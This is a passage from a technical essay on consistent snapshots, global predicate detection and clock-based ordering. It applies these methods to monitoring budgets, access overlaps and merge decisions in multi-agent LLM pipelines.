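1. Suppose a late event comes immediately before an early one. They belong to different agents, because each agent's early events all come before its late ones.
2. The early event cannot be the receipt of a message that the late event sent. The sender would have sent a marker first, and the marker would have arrived first. The receiver would then have recorded its state before the message arrived, so the receipt would be late.
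3. The two events therefore don't depend on each other. Swapping them gives another possible run, with the same state after both.
4. Repeated swaps move all the early events to the front. The state after the last early event is the recorded state.

In the example, the system would have passed through the recorded state if C had sent its 5 dollars just before A sent its 10.

*Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) points out that no protocol for asynchronous systems can guarantee that the state it records really occurred. Agents can guarantee this if they share a clock and message delays have a limit. One agent announces a recording time far enough ahead for the announcement to reach everyone, and they all record their states at that time.

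### Stable properties

A stable property stays true once it becomes true. Chandy and Lamport's examples are that a computation has terminated, that the system is deadlocked, and that all tokens in a token ring have disappeared. To check such a property, the monitor takes a snapshot and evaluates the property on the recorded state:

- If the property is true there, it is also true when the snapshot ends, because the end state is reachable from the recorded state.
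- If it is false there, it was also false when the snapshot started. Otherwise it would have stayed true in the recorded state. It may have become true since then.

A monitor that keeps taking snapshots is therefore sound for stable properties. It is also complete, as long as the snapshots finish, because the first snapshot to start after the property becomes true will show it.

A property's stability can depend on the channels. "All agents are idle" is not stable, because a message in transit may give one of them more work. Adding "and all channels are empty" makes it stable if nothing outside the system can restart the agents. In an agent pipeline, a user's new request can restart idle agents, and a timeout can break a deadlock. Chandy and Lamport handle restarts by numbering the phases of the computation, so that "phase 7 has terminated" stays true whatever happens in phase 8.

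A snapshot proves more about the budgets than about an arbitrary property, because the order of events doesn't affect the total. If a snapshot shows 95 dollars, at least one early event must have changed the total. The real total stopped being 100 when the first such event happened, so the violation was real even if a later event restored the money. A snapshot that shows 100 is weaker evidence, since two errors may have cancelled out.

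### Why a brief violation can escape every snapshot

For most other properties, a snapshot can be wrong in both directions. Consider two more rules for the same run:

- **No more than 10 dollars may be in transit at once.** The run broke this rule after step 3, when 15 dollars were in transit. The snapshot shows only 5.
- **No two balances may differ by more than 30 dollars.** The run never broke this rule. The snapshot shows balances of 50 and 15, which differ by 35.

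A monitor that relied on the snapshot would miss the real violation and report one that never happened. Taking snapshots more often doesn't fix this, because a snapshot can miss a violation that begins and ends while it is in progress, as this one did. To find every violation that could have occurred, a monitor has to search all consistent cuts, not just the recorded one.

### What the algorithm assumes

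The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the system:

- **Channels deliver every message intact, once and in the order sent.** If the 10 dollars overtake the marker from A to B, B records 40 and the total is 110 again.
- **Every agent eventually records its state and forwards the markers.** If one crashes first, the snapshot never finishes, and the monitor gets no total rather than a wrong one.
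- **Markers can reach every agent**, either directly or through other agents.
- **The set of agents and channels is fixed.**
- **Agents share no memory.** If A hands over 10 dollars through a shared file, no marker travels with the money, and the monitor may count it twice.

Several later algorithms work on channels that reorder messages. A common approach is to add a flag to each message showing whether the sender had recorded its state before sending it. If the flag shows that it had, and B hasn't yet recorded its own state, B records it before accepting the money. The 10 dollars then can't cause an error, even if they arrive before messages sent earlier.

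The agents also need to know when the last unflagged message has arrived, since any unflagged message may contain money in transit. Ravishankar, Kulkarni and Vaidya compare the solutions in *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025). In Lai and Yang's algorithm, agents exchange lists of all messages they have sent and received. Mattern's algorithm replaces the lists with counts. The number of control messages in both still grows with the square of the number of agents, as it does in the original algorithm. If every agent has a channel to every other, the original needs six markers for three agents and 9,900 for a hundred. Garg and colleagues reduced the growth to n log w, where n is the number of agents and w is the average number of messages in a channel.

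*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes another way to take a snapshot when agents already keep logical clocks. A logical clock is a counter that each agent raises at every step and sets higher than the value on any message it receives. The agents choose a clock value in advance, and each records its state just before its clock first passes that value.

### Snapshots of agent pipelines

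In an agent pipeline, the markers should be handled by the harness, the ordinary program that builds the model's prompts and carries out its tool calls. A language model might ignore a marker. It might also read the marker as an instruction and change what it does, but Chandy and Lamport require that the snapshot leave the underlying computation unchanged.

**A model call in progress** is fairly easy to handle. The harness can record the prompt and that the agent is waiting, and the budget doesn't change until the harness acts on the model's output. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, includes messages and pending model actions in its checkpoints. But it leaves out active tasks and the state of outside providers, so its checkpoints don't cover everything that could affect a total. The "Snapshot Mode" in *Repair or Resample?* records a complete run for later replay, not a consistent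 cut.

**Outside services** are harder to include in a snapshot because they don't forward markers. Suppose A pays 10 dollars to a service and the connection drops before the reply arrives. Participants in a distributed database would run a recovery protocol to find out what happened. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) observe in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that third-party tools run no such protocol. The outcome stays unknown until the tool offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query. Until then, a snapshot can show only that the agents have either 90 or 100 dollars left.

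Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared interface with four optional hints about each tool, such as whether it only reads data. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 MCP tools and found that 26.0% had none of these hints. None of the four covers how an agent can find out whether an earlier call took effect. A November 2025 revision of the protocol added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a handle for checking on a call, but the handle can get lost before it reaches the caller.

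A designer can put a proxy in front of a service to forward the markers. When a marker arrives, the proxy holds back new requests and waits for all open calls to return, so that nothing is in transit between the proxy and the service when it records the service's state. This works only if all access to the service goes through the proxy, and a single call that never returns blocks the snapshot.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses proxies, but to restore earlier states. The system saves local files and processes between tool calls. Remote services may offer neither snapshots nor undo, so for each remote change it records an action that would reverse it. Guo and colleagues warn that capturing local and remote state independently could produce an environment that never existed. The system records only the agent's own changes to a service, so a monitor can't get the service's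 full state from that record, because other customers may also have changed it.

**Subagents** break the assumption of a fixed set of agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, notes that agents start subagents across processes and machines. This can cause errors in both directions:

- B gives 10 dollars to a new subagent D and then receives its first marker. B records 20. If the monitor doesn't know about D, the total is 90.
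- A records 50 and then gives 10 dollars to a new subagent D. D passes the money to C before A's marker reaches C. C records 30, and the total is 110.

Treating the creation of a subagent as a message prevents both errors. In the first case, B reports D to the monitor and sends D a marker. In the second, D learns at creation that its parent has already recorded its state, and it sends a marker to C before sending the money.

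Consistency guarantees only that the parts of a snapshot fit together, so a correct snapshot can still contain unfinished or faulty work. Ravishankar and colleagues note that the original algorithm may capture a database halfway through a transaction, so their own algorithm records only committed transactions and the transactions those depend on. An agent's snapshot can similarly contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions, according to *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026).

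### Snapshot queries for agents

*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) proposes using snapshots to answer questions about running agents. Each agent logs its messages and state changes. A snapshot at time t consists of the logs of all relevant agents up to t. The monitor finds these agents by starting with the root agent's log and following the invocations recorded in each log. These can include agents that the pipeline selected during the run.

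The proposal distinguishes four kinds of query:

| Query | Example | Can a snapshot answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Has A reached a certain state? | Yes, from A alone |
| Composite | Have A, B and C reached states x, y and z? | Yes, if the answer is stable |
| Historical | How many suspensions have A and B had? | Yes, as of a past time |
| Relationship | What was A's state when B was in state y? | Only if a snapshot caught B in state y |

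The wording of a composite query can determine whether it is stable. In Biswas's model, an agent that has terminated may later receive a cancel message and begin to undo its work. This would make "every agent is now in the terminated state" false after it had been true, while "every agent has terminated at some point" would remain true and is therefore stable.

The method replaces markers with synchronized clocks, which an asynchronous pipeline doesn't have. If the clocks differ by at most a known skew, Biswas reads a parent's log up to t and the logs of the agents it invoked up to t + skew. This captures everything the parent had heard from them by t, but it can miss the sending of messages that went the other way. If the parent sends a suspend message just after t, the invoked agent's log may show the receipt while the parent's log doesn't show the sending. A monitor could repair this by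 deleting any receipt without a matching send, along with everything later in that agent's log.

Biswas reports no implementation or test, so it's unknown how well the method would work on real agents or what it would cost.

### When two monitors compare snapshots

Suppose a second monitor asks C to start another snapshot between steps 2 and 3 of the budget run. This snapshot can record balances of 40, 30 and 20, with 10 dollars in transit from A to B. Both snapshots total 100, but the first includes C's transfer and not A's, while the second includes A's and not C's. No run can pass through both states, so neither snapshot is the earlier one. A monitor that took the second to be later would conclude that C's balance had risen from 15 to 20, although C never received any money.

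The CALM theorem helps explain when such conflicts are avoidable. *Keeping CALM* (2019) presents a version in which a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information never invalidates an earlier output. For example, "A has sent at least 10 dollars" remains true whatever else the monitor learns, but further information could show that "A has sent no money" is false.

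Hellerstein (2026), in *Complete CALM*, extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable answers, which include snapshots. Processes can answer without coordination if their answers never conflict, meaning that some acceptable answer always includes everything they have said. Otherwise they need to rule out some of the possible answers together, for example with locks or a consensus protocol. Hellerstein proves two results about snapshots:

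- **Each process can answer its own requests for a consistent global snapshot without coordination.** The snapshot must contain every update in the request's causal past and none that the request causally precedes. The causal past itself is always an acceptable answer, and later events can't add anything to it.
- **Snapshots that must all fit one order need coordination.** Suppose process p makes an update and then takes a snapshot, and q does the same, with no messages between them. Each snapshot contains only its own process's update. In a single order, p's snapshot must come before q's update, and q's snapshot must come before p's update. But each update comes before its own process's snapshot, so the order would have to run in a circle.

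The first result guarantees that the cut is consistent, but not that it is recent. A monitor that loses contact with the agents can still check properties against the last consistent cut it has, even if that cut is hours old. If a stable property is true in the old cut, it is still true now, because the present state is reachable from any consistent cut of the run. If the property is false there, it may have become true hours ago. The marker algorithm avoids this problem by including every event that happened before the snapshot started, but it has to reach every agent to do so.

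Two monitors can therefore check for deadlock separately, and if either one finds it, the other can rely on that result. They can't compare their snapshots to determine what changed in between unless one snapshot contains everything in the other. But they can merge them by taking the later recorded point for each agent. The result is a consistent cut because each snapshot contains the causal past of its events. Here, the merged state has balances of 40, 30 and 15, with 10 and 5 dollars in transit, for a total of 100. Merging comes too late if either monitor has already acted on its own snapshot.

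If all snapshots have to fit one order, the simplest solution is to have a single monitor take them, finishing each before starting the next. Each snapshot then contains everything in the one before. Two monitors taking their own snapshots would have to agree on an order before using the results. If they lost contact, they would have to either wait or risk giving conflicting answers. Hellerstein proves that no system in which each process answers its own requests can avoid this choice.

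## Detecting an overlap between agents that no snapshot recorded

Suppose one agent, the Deployer, puts new code into production, and another, the Migrator, changes the structure of the production database. Both need write access to production while they work, but they must never hold it at the same time, because new code could then run against a half-changed database. An overlap might last only two seconds, and snapshots taken before and after it would show nothing wrong, so the monitor has to work from the record of events.

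The simplest run has four events. The Deployer acquires write access and releases it, and the Migrator does the same. Each gets temporary credentials from its own harness, and the two exchange no messages. All nine cuts are therefore consistent. The diagram shows each one as a pair of event counts, with the Deployer's first:

```
                (0,0)
            (1,0)   (0,1)
        (2,0)   (1,1)   (0,2)
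            (2,1)   (1,2)
                (2,2)
```

An execution starts at the top and moves down one row whenever an agent performs its next event. Six paths lead to the bottom, and four of them pass through the middle cut, (1,1), the only cut in which both agents hold access. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice, because any two consistent cuts have a smallest consistent cut that contains both and a largest one that both contain.

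### Possibly and definitely

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, define two ways in which a condition can hold in a recorded run:

- **Possibly:** at least one order of events that fits the record passes through a state where the condition is true.
- **Definitely:** every order that fits the record passes through such a state, though not necessarily the same one.

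Marzullo and Neiger, in *Detection of Global State Predicates*, use the same two definitions for conditions that need not be stable. In the example, the agents possibly overlapped, but not definitely, because the path through (2,0) and the path through (0,2) both avoid the overlap.

Messages between the agents can rule out an overlap or make it definite. If the Deployer sends "done" when it releases access, and the Migrator waits for that message before acquiring access, (1,1) is no longer consistent, so an overlap is impossible. Suppose instead that each agent announces its acquisition and receives the other's announcement before it releases access. Both acquisitions then come before both releases in every order, so the overlap is definite.

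Cooper and Marzullo's algorithms work through the lattice row by row. To check "possibly", the monitor builds each row from the one above and stops at the first cut where the condition is true. To check "definitely", it deletes every cut where the condition is true and builds the next row only from the cuts that remain. If a row is empty, the condition becomes true at some point in every possible order of events. In the example, the monitor deletes (1,1), but paths through (2,0) and (0,2) still reach the bottom, so "definitely" is false.

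The monitor can do this while the agents are still running. The counters in an event's vector clock add up to the number of the first row in which that event can appear. So once every agent has sent the monitor an event whose counters add up to at least 50, for example, the monitor can build every row up to row 50.

### Which verdict to act on

When a rule forbids a state, a cautious overseer should act on "possibly". Cooper and Marzullo argue that if an erroneous state was possible, this "almost certainly indicates a bug", even if the state did not occur in this run. The record shows nothing that prevented the agents from overlapping, so they could overlap next time if the timing is slightly different. In the terms used earlier, an alarm on "possibly" is complete and an alarm on "definitely" is sound.

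Waiting for "definitely" is especially risky when the agents don't communicate. If neither holds access at the start or the end of the run, all of the Deployer's events could have come before all of the Migrator's, so the overlap is never definite. A monitor that acted only on definite overlaps would never raise an alarm about these agents.

Stoller (2000), in *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks*, suggests issuing a warning for a possible violation and an error for a definite one when testing a system. In production, a warning could block new write access for all agents until someone has compared the two sets of changes. An error could trigger restoring the database from a backup.

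The overseer should require "definitely" instead when a state has to occur. For example, a migration might be safe only if a backup server and a standby database were both running at some moment. "Possibly" is too weak here, because the two may never have run at the same time.

Both verdicts are about the past, and the overlap may be over by the time the monitor reports it. Cooper and Marzullo add a third verdict, "currently", to catch a condition while it lasts. An agent may acquire access freely, but before it releases access it notifies the monitor and waits. The monitor processes all notifications sent up to that point, checks for an overlap and then lets the agent continue. This takes little computation, but it changes the run, and Cooper and Marzullo warn that blocking can make a condition more or less likely. Here it would probably make overlaps more likely, since each agent keeps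 its access for longer than it needs.

### The cost of searching every cut

The row-by-row algorithms take time proportional to the number of consistent cuts. With ten agents, 100 events each and no messages, each agent can be at any of 101 points, so there are 101¹⁰ cuts, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. A monitor that checked a billion cuts per second would need about 3,500 years. Messages rule out many cuts, but agents that work independently send few messages.

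The monitor can check the access rule without this search by taking two agents at a time. Each pair has at most 101² = 10,201 cuts, and ten agents form 45 pairs, so there are at most 459,045 cuts to check. This works for "possibly", since an overlap among the ten agents is possible exactly when it is possible for at least one pair. It can fail for "definitely", because every order might contain some overlap even though no single pair overlaps in all of them.

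### Conjunctions of local conditions

The monitor can avoid even the smaller search if the condition is a conjunction of local conditions, meaning that each part depends on only one agent. An example is "the Deployer has write access and the Migrator has write access." The condition "the Deployer and the Migrator are changing the same table" doesn't qualify because it compares the two agents' states.

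Stoller describes an algorithm by Garg and Waldecker for such conjunctions. For the access rule, it works as follows:

1. Each agent reports the periods in which it held access, with the vector clocks of the acquisition and the release. The monitor keeps one queue of periods for each agent.
2. The monitor compares the periods at the front of the queues. If one of them ended before another began, in the causal order, it removes the one that ended.
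3. It repeats this until no front period ended before another began. If every queue still has a period in it, the monitor reports a possible overlap. If a queue is empty, it waits for more reports.

Suppose each agent now sends "done" as part of every release. The Migrator waits for the Deployer's "done" before its first migration, and the Deployer waits for the Migrator's "done" before its second deployment. But the Migrator then starts a second migration without waiting. The clocks below list the Deployer's counter first.

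| Period | Access acquired | Access released |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Migration 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Deployment 2 | (4, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Migration 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 5) |

The two events missing from the table are the receipts of "done". The monitor makes three comparisons:

- **Deployment 1 and migration 1.** Deployment 1 ended with the Deployer's second event. The clock at the start of migration 1 already counts two Deployer events, so deployment 1 was over. The monitor removes it.
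- **Deployment 2 and migration 1.** Migration 1 ended with the Migrator's third event, and the clock at the start of deployment 2 counts three Migrator events. The monitor removes migration 1.
- **Deployment 2 and migration 2.** Deployment 2 ended with the Deployer's fifth event, but migration 2 began with a count of only two. Migration 2 ended with the Migrator's fifth event, but deployment 2 began with a count of only three. Neither was over when the other began, so the monitor reports a possible overlap.

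The monitor can safely remove a period that ended before another agent's front period began, because it also ended before all of that agent's later periods and so can't be part of any overlap still to be found. The monitor never has to return to a removed period, which keeps the number of comparisons low. For a condition that involves all ten agents, with 100 periods each, it removes at most 1,000 periods and compares each new front period with nine others, so it makes about 9,000 comparisons instead of checking 10²⁰ cuts.

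### General conditions

No fast method is known for detecting arbitrary conditions. *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) proves that deciding whether a condition possibly held is NP-complete. Checking whether the condition held at a proposed cut is easy, but an algorithm that could always find such a cut quickly would also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

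According to *On Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Computations*, the problem becomes NP-complete when the condition contains alternatives, even if each agent appears only once, as in "agent 1 or agent 2 has write access, and agent 3 or agent 4 has write access, and so on". A monitor could choose one alternative from each pair and run the elimination procedure on every combination. Ten agents give only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which are easy to check, but a hundred give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so the hardness result is a much smaller obstacle for the smaller pipeline.

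### Narrowing the search with slices

Many conditions combine a part that takes little computation to check with one that takes a lot. For example, an overseer might care about overlaps only if the two agents' changes conflict. Checking for a conflict might mean running a test suite, so the monitor should do it for as few cuts as possible.

In *Techniques and Applications of Computation Slicing*, Mittal and Garg propose first computing a slice, a reduced version of the run that keeps every consistent cut where a given condition is true and as few others as possible. In the run with two deployments and two migrations, 17 cuts are consistent, but both agents hold access in only one of them, (4,4). The monitor therefore needs to test for conflicting changes only at that cut. Mittal and Garg's own example has three processes and a condition that mixes multiplication with simple bounds. Slicing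 on two of the bounds reduces 28 cuts to six.

Slicing works best for regular conditions. A condition is regular if, whenever two consistent cuts satisfy it, their intersection and union do too. The intersection takes the earlier of the two recorded points for each agent, and the union takes the later one. Every conjunction of local conditions is regular, because each agent's state in the intersection or union comes from one of the original cuts, where its local condition was true. The condition "at least one agent has write access" is not regular. In the first run, it is true in (1,0) and (0,1) but false in their intersection, (0,0), where neither agent has access.

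For a regular condition, the slice contains exactly the cuts that satisfy the condition. *A Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection* (Chauhan, Garg and colleagues, 2013) describes the slice as a list of the earliest satisfying cut containing each event. Every other satisfying cut is a union of cuts on this list. To find an entry, the monitor starts from the smallest consistent cut that contains the event. If the condition is false there, the monitor can identify an agent on which the cut must advance before the condition can become true. It advances the cut on that agent and checks again.

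With n agents, this takes time proportional to n² times the number of events, while Mittal and Garg's method for conjunctions takes time proportional only to the number of events. Chauhan and colleagues also split the work among slicing processes, one per agent, so no single process has to receive and store everything.

Slicing doesn't remove the hardness result, because computing the exact slice for an arbitrary condition is itself intractable. Mittal and Garg instead combine the slices for simpler parts of the condition into an approximate slice. This slice includes every cut that satisfies the condition, so the monitor doesn't miss a violation, but it may also include unnecessary cuts that take time to check.

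### Clocks with a known maximum error

All these methods can raise false alarms if they rely only on messages. If the Deployer finishes on Monday and the Migrator starts on Tuesday, with no message between them, the monitor reports a possible overlap. An overseer who gets many alarms like this will stop reading them.

Synchronized clocks can rule out such cases. Let ε be the largest possible difference between any two agents' clocks at the same moment. If every clock is within 5 ms of the true time, for example, ε is 10 ms. An event certainly happened before another if its timestamp is more than ε earlier. The monitor searches only the cuts that satisfy both this rule and the causal order. Researchers use the term partial synchrony for this setting, in which clock error is bounded but messages may take any amount of time.

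Suppose the Deployer's record shows that it held access for four seconds, and the Migrator then held access for several seconds. With ε = 10 ms, the verdict depends on the two timestamps in the middle:

| Migrator's recorded acquisition | Did they overlap? |
|---|---|
| 500 ms after the Deployer's release | No |
| 4 ms after the Deployer's release | Possibly |
| 4 ms before the Deployer's release | Possibly |
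| 500 ms before the Deployer's release | Definitely |

In the last case, the monitor can also identify a state that the system certainly passed through, which Stoller treats as a separate, stronger verdict. Roughly, the monitor can prove any overlap that lasts longer than the clock error, while shorter ones remain uncertain.

Clocks also shrink the search. If all steps have similar lengths and are much longer than the clock error, each state of one agent can coincide with at most three states of any other. Stoller uses this to show that the number of cuts grows only linearly with the number of events per agent. For ten agents with 100 events each, there are at most 101 × 3⁹ cuts, or about two million, which is far below 10²⁰. The number still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

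Agents can use time to coordinate, which a record of messages doesn't show. Stoller gives the example of a lease, a permission that expires at a set time. If the Deployer's credentials expire at 12:10 and the Migrator waits until 12:11, they have coordinated without sending any messages. A monitor that uses only the causal order would report a possible overlap, but one that reads the clocks would not. Production credentials often expire this way, so these false alarms could be common.

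Stoller's algorithms use only clocks, because tracking causal order requires changing every program that sends messages. Marzullo and Neiger's earlier method combines clock order with causal order, which rules out more cuts than either does alone. A pipeline's harness already handles the agents' messages, so combining the two should usually be practical for agents.

A monitor used to find bugs should report every possible overlap, not just the first. Koll, Momtaz and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Predicate Detection over Partially Synchronous Continuous-Time Signals*, point out that after a designer fixes one violation, a different clock error may produce another in the next run. Continuous signals can have infinitely many violating cuts, so their method reports the earliest and latest cut of each group. Every cut between them is also a violation.

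### Experiments on speed and accuracy

Researchers have measured how many false alarms the clocks prevent, what happens if ε is wrong, and how much computing time an exact answer takes. Most of these experiments used simulated systems, and none involved language-model agents.

*Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) examines monitors whose assumptions about clocks don't match the system. In one experiment, a monitor that ignored clocks looked for moments when every process met its local condition at once. The system's clocks differed by at most 200 ticks, so some of the moments it reported were impossible. These false alarms were more common with more processes and with rarer local conditions. When each process met its condition at 1% of ticks, 43.7% of reports were false with five processes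 and 93.5% with 20. The figure fell to 4.7% when the conditions were true at 3% of ticks.

They also considered a monitor that uses clocks but assumes the wrong ε. If the assumed value is too large, the monitor raises false alarms but misses nothing. If it is too small, the monitor misses violations but raises no false alarms. By their formula, a monitor that assumes 100 ticks when the true value is 200 finds 73% of possible coincidences between two processes, but only 0.3% of those among 20.

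*Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) tested a fast check that misses no possible overlap. Applied to an access rule, the check treats every agent as if it had kept its access until ε after the recorded release, and looks for overlaps in a single pass. It raises false alarms because it ignores messages. In a simulation of ten processes with ε = 100 ticks, it found every moment when all ten processes' conditions could have been true at once, but only 1.3% to 29.5% of its reports were correct, depending on how often the conditions were true.

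Shorter extensions gave fewer false alarms but more misses. In the setting where conditions were true most often, an extension of ε/2 found 95.6% of the cases, and 38.4% of the reports were correct. An extension of ε/10 found only 0.9% of the cases, but 92.9% of the reports were correct.

Tekken Valapil and colleagues therefore used the fast check as a filter. When it finds a possible violation, an exact solver examines that part of the run, including the messages. The solver removes all false alarms, and with the full extension the filter misses no violations. They tested the combination on processes that take turns using a shared resource according to their clocks, which is close to the access rule. The combination reduced the computation needed for monitoring by 85% to 95%.

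Later work shows that a filter doesn't always save this much. In *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony*, Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024) developed a faster monitor for rules about how signals change over time. It lets each change happen anywhere within ε of its timestamp but doesn't check whether the chosen times are consistent with each other, so it includes some runs that could not have happened. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is still correct, because it holds for all the runs included. But the monitor sometimes returns "not yet known" when an exact monitor would reach a verdict.

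An extended journal version reports these running times:

| System | Exact monitor | Fastest approximate monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Random signals | Up to the limit of 600 s | Under 1.4 ms on average |
| Water tanks, 1 s of data | 1.9 to 45 s | Under 10 µs |
| Drones keeping apart, 1 s of data | 2.7 to 322 s, with two cases over the limit of 360 s | 14 µs to 15.8 ms |

The exact monitor took longer to check the data from the tanks and drones than they had taken to produce it, so it could not have kept up with them. These were difficult cases. The systems recorded a value every 50 ms, and the two drone cases in which the monitor ran out of time had four drones and an ε of 200 or 250 ms, so it had to consider several possible positions of each drone at every moment.

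One rule tested on the random signals has the same form as the access rule. It requires that at every moment at least one of two conditions is true, for example "the Deployer has no access" or "the Migrator has no access". In 0% to 43% of runs, depending on the setting, the exact monitor reached a verdict and the approximate one did not. Many runs were easy because their first or last moment settled the verdict. Among the harder runs, the approximate monitor failed to reach the exact monitor's verdict in 52.4%.

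Running the exact monitor only when the approximate one gave no verdict saved 21.4% of the total time. The approximate monitor left 32.9% of the runs undecided, but these tended to take longer to check and accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's running time. The large savings in the 2020 study therefore may not carry over to other systems.

Bonakdarpour and colleagues also built a version that works while the system runs. It gives verdicts only up to ε before the latest data, because a later report could still change the verdict on anything more recent. It processed each new portion of data in less than 2 ms on average, and this time stayed nearly constant as the run grew longer.

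### Agents whose steps last seconds

How accurate clocks need to be depends on how fast the events are. Elbakoury and Sharma (2026), in *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, study the machines that train and run AI models, where many operations last only microseconds. Computers commonly set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which the paper says is accurate to within 0.5 to 2 ms. In the paper's example, a message takes 50 µs to reach a machine whose clock is 250 µs slow, so it appears to arrive 200 µs before it was sent. In a test on five real machines, 45% of 100,000 probes appeared in the wrong order. The more accurate Precision Time Protocol can reduce the error to about 100 nanoseconds within a cluster, although many of the paper's results for large clusters are illustrations, not measurements.

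Elbakoury and Sharma give a formula for how often NTP clocks reverse two events, allowing for occasional large errors. It gives 49.4% for events 6 µs apart, 0.9% for a gap of 2 ms, and about one in a billion for a gap of 10 ms. An agent's step often lasts several seconds because it includes a call to a language model. Although NTP clocks are useless for ordering operations on a chip, they should therefore be good enough for ordering most steps of an agent.

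Suppose ten agents each perform 100 events, at random times averaging ten seconds apart, and ε is 10 ms. Only about nine pairs of events from different agents would then be close enough for their order to be uncertain. A run with a fully known order passes through 1,001 states, and each isolated uncertain pair adds one more possible state. By this rough calculation, the monitor would have to check about 1,010 cuts instead of 1.1 × 10²⁰, so it could search them all, even for conditions with no helpful structure. No published experiment has tested this on real agents.

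The assumption of random times is wrong for handovers. If the Migrator is waiting for access, it may acquire access 2 ms after the Deployer releases it. The two timestamps are then too close to order, so the monitor reports a possible overlap at every correct handover. To prevent this, the harness should record the messages that pass access from one agent to the other, since these prove that the release came first. An agent that starts several tool calls at once can also produce events only milliseconds apart.

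Elbakoury and Sharma's design likewise uses timestamps for events that are far apart and a logical clock for those that are close together. The logical clock is a compressed vector clock that never misses a causal link but occasionally reports one that doesn't exist. In a test with four participants, it reported 468 false links in 200 million comparisons. Elbakoury and Sharma consider this acceptable for finding the cause of slow performance. The compressed clock is less suitable for checking an access rule, because a false causal link could hide a real overlap. With only ten agents, a full vector clock is small enough not to need compression.

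The clock error can change, for example when a machine loses contact with its time server. For an outside service, the provider may never have stated it. Elbakoury and Sharma attach an error estimate to every timestamp and increase it when synchronization gets worse. Stoller's algorithms can use such varying estimates directly. If only a fixed value is available, it should err on the high side, because too small a value causes missed violations. For slow agents, this does little harm. In the calculation above, raising ε from 10 to 100 ms increases the number of uncertain pairs from about nine to about 90.

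To conclude that no overlap occurred before noon, the monitor needs a report from every agent with a timestamp later than noon plus ε, and the timestamps must enclose the whole time in which each agent could write. Accurate clocks don't make these reports arrive sooner. An agent waiting for a long model call may send nothing for minutes. Stoller suggests that a process in this position periodically report that its state hasn't changed. If an agent stops reporting altogether, the verdict for that period stays at "not yet known".

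## A merge decision based on test results that may be out of date

The Committer in the coding pipeline can't wait for a complete record of the run before deciding whether to merge a patch. It has to decide using the messages it has received so far, and a newer test result may still be on its way. Bollig designed Causal Past Logic for decisions like this. A rule in this logic refers only to events in the causal past of the decision, so the agent making the decision can always check it. The Committer can't tell from messages alone whether the tests are passing at the moment of the merge.

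### Workflows in ZipperGen

Bollig built the logic into ZipperGen, an open-source Python framework for coordinating agents. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes how it works. A designer writes one global workflow that lists all the agents' messages, actions and decisions. ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent, a step called projection. An action can be a language model call, a tool call or human input, and the framework treats each as a black box.

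Every conditional and every loop has an owner, the one agent that makes the choice. The other agents may be unable to observe it, so the projection adds control messages to inform them. In one example, agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to repeat a loop, and agent B has to take one step in each round. B can't learn the number of rounds from ordinary messages, so any correct implementation has to send B a signal every time.

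Control messages also keep agents from processing messages in the wrong order. In another example, a Planner sends a plan to a human Reviewer and then to an Executor, who work at the same time and both report to an Orchestrator. The Executor may finish first. If the Orchestrator processed whatever arrived first, it could take the result before the critique and leave the workflow with no valid way to finish. To prevent this, the Planner uses a control message to tell the Orchestrator to expect a critique, and the Orchestrator takes the critique first.

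Bollig and his co-authors prove that the projected programs never deadlock, whatever the language models output, but not that the outputs are correct. If the designer wants an action to come causally after an approval, the workflow has to require it, and projection then preserves that order. In the review example, the Executor carries out the plan without waiting for the critique.

Besides the right order, a merge requires that the results be positive and that they be about the candidate, Bollig's term for the version that the Committer is about to merge. The designer can express these requirements on the results with a guard, a condition that determines which branch of a conditional the owner takes or whether a loop continues.

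### The operators

An event is visible to an agent if it is in the agent's causal past or is the agent's own current event. A guard in Causal Past Logic can combine the following operators with "and", "or" and "not":

| Formula | Meaning at an event of agent A |
|---|---|
| Y φ ("previous") | A has an earlier event, and φ was true at the most recent one |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ was true at this or an earlier event of A, and φ has been true at every event of A after that |
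| @B(φ) | Some event of B is visible, and φ was true at the latest one |
| @B.x | The value of variable x at B's latest visible event |

For instance, @Security(¬alert S cleared) means that, as of its latest visible event, the Security agent had issued a clearance and had not raised an alert since.

"Previous" and "since" only look back over one agent's events, which have a fixed order. Referring to another agent requires @, which selects that agent's latest visible event. A guard therefore never depends on the order of concurrent events. The visible events also form a consistent cut, so the Committer's view may be out of date, but it never includes an event without the events that causally precede it.

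The logic is adapted from PT-DTL, a past-time logic for distributed systems that Sen, Vardhan and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*. A PT-DTL formula belongs to one process and can refer to the states of other processes, as far as information about them has reached it. Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez, in *Runtime Verification for Decentralized and Distributed Systems*, describe PT-DTL as a way to express what particular agents know. PT-DTL monitors check a running program for violations, whereas Bollig makes the formula part of the program and uses its value to determine what happens next.

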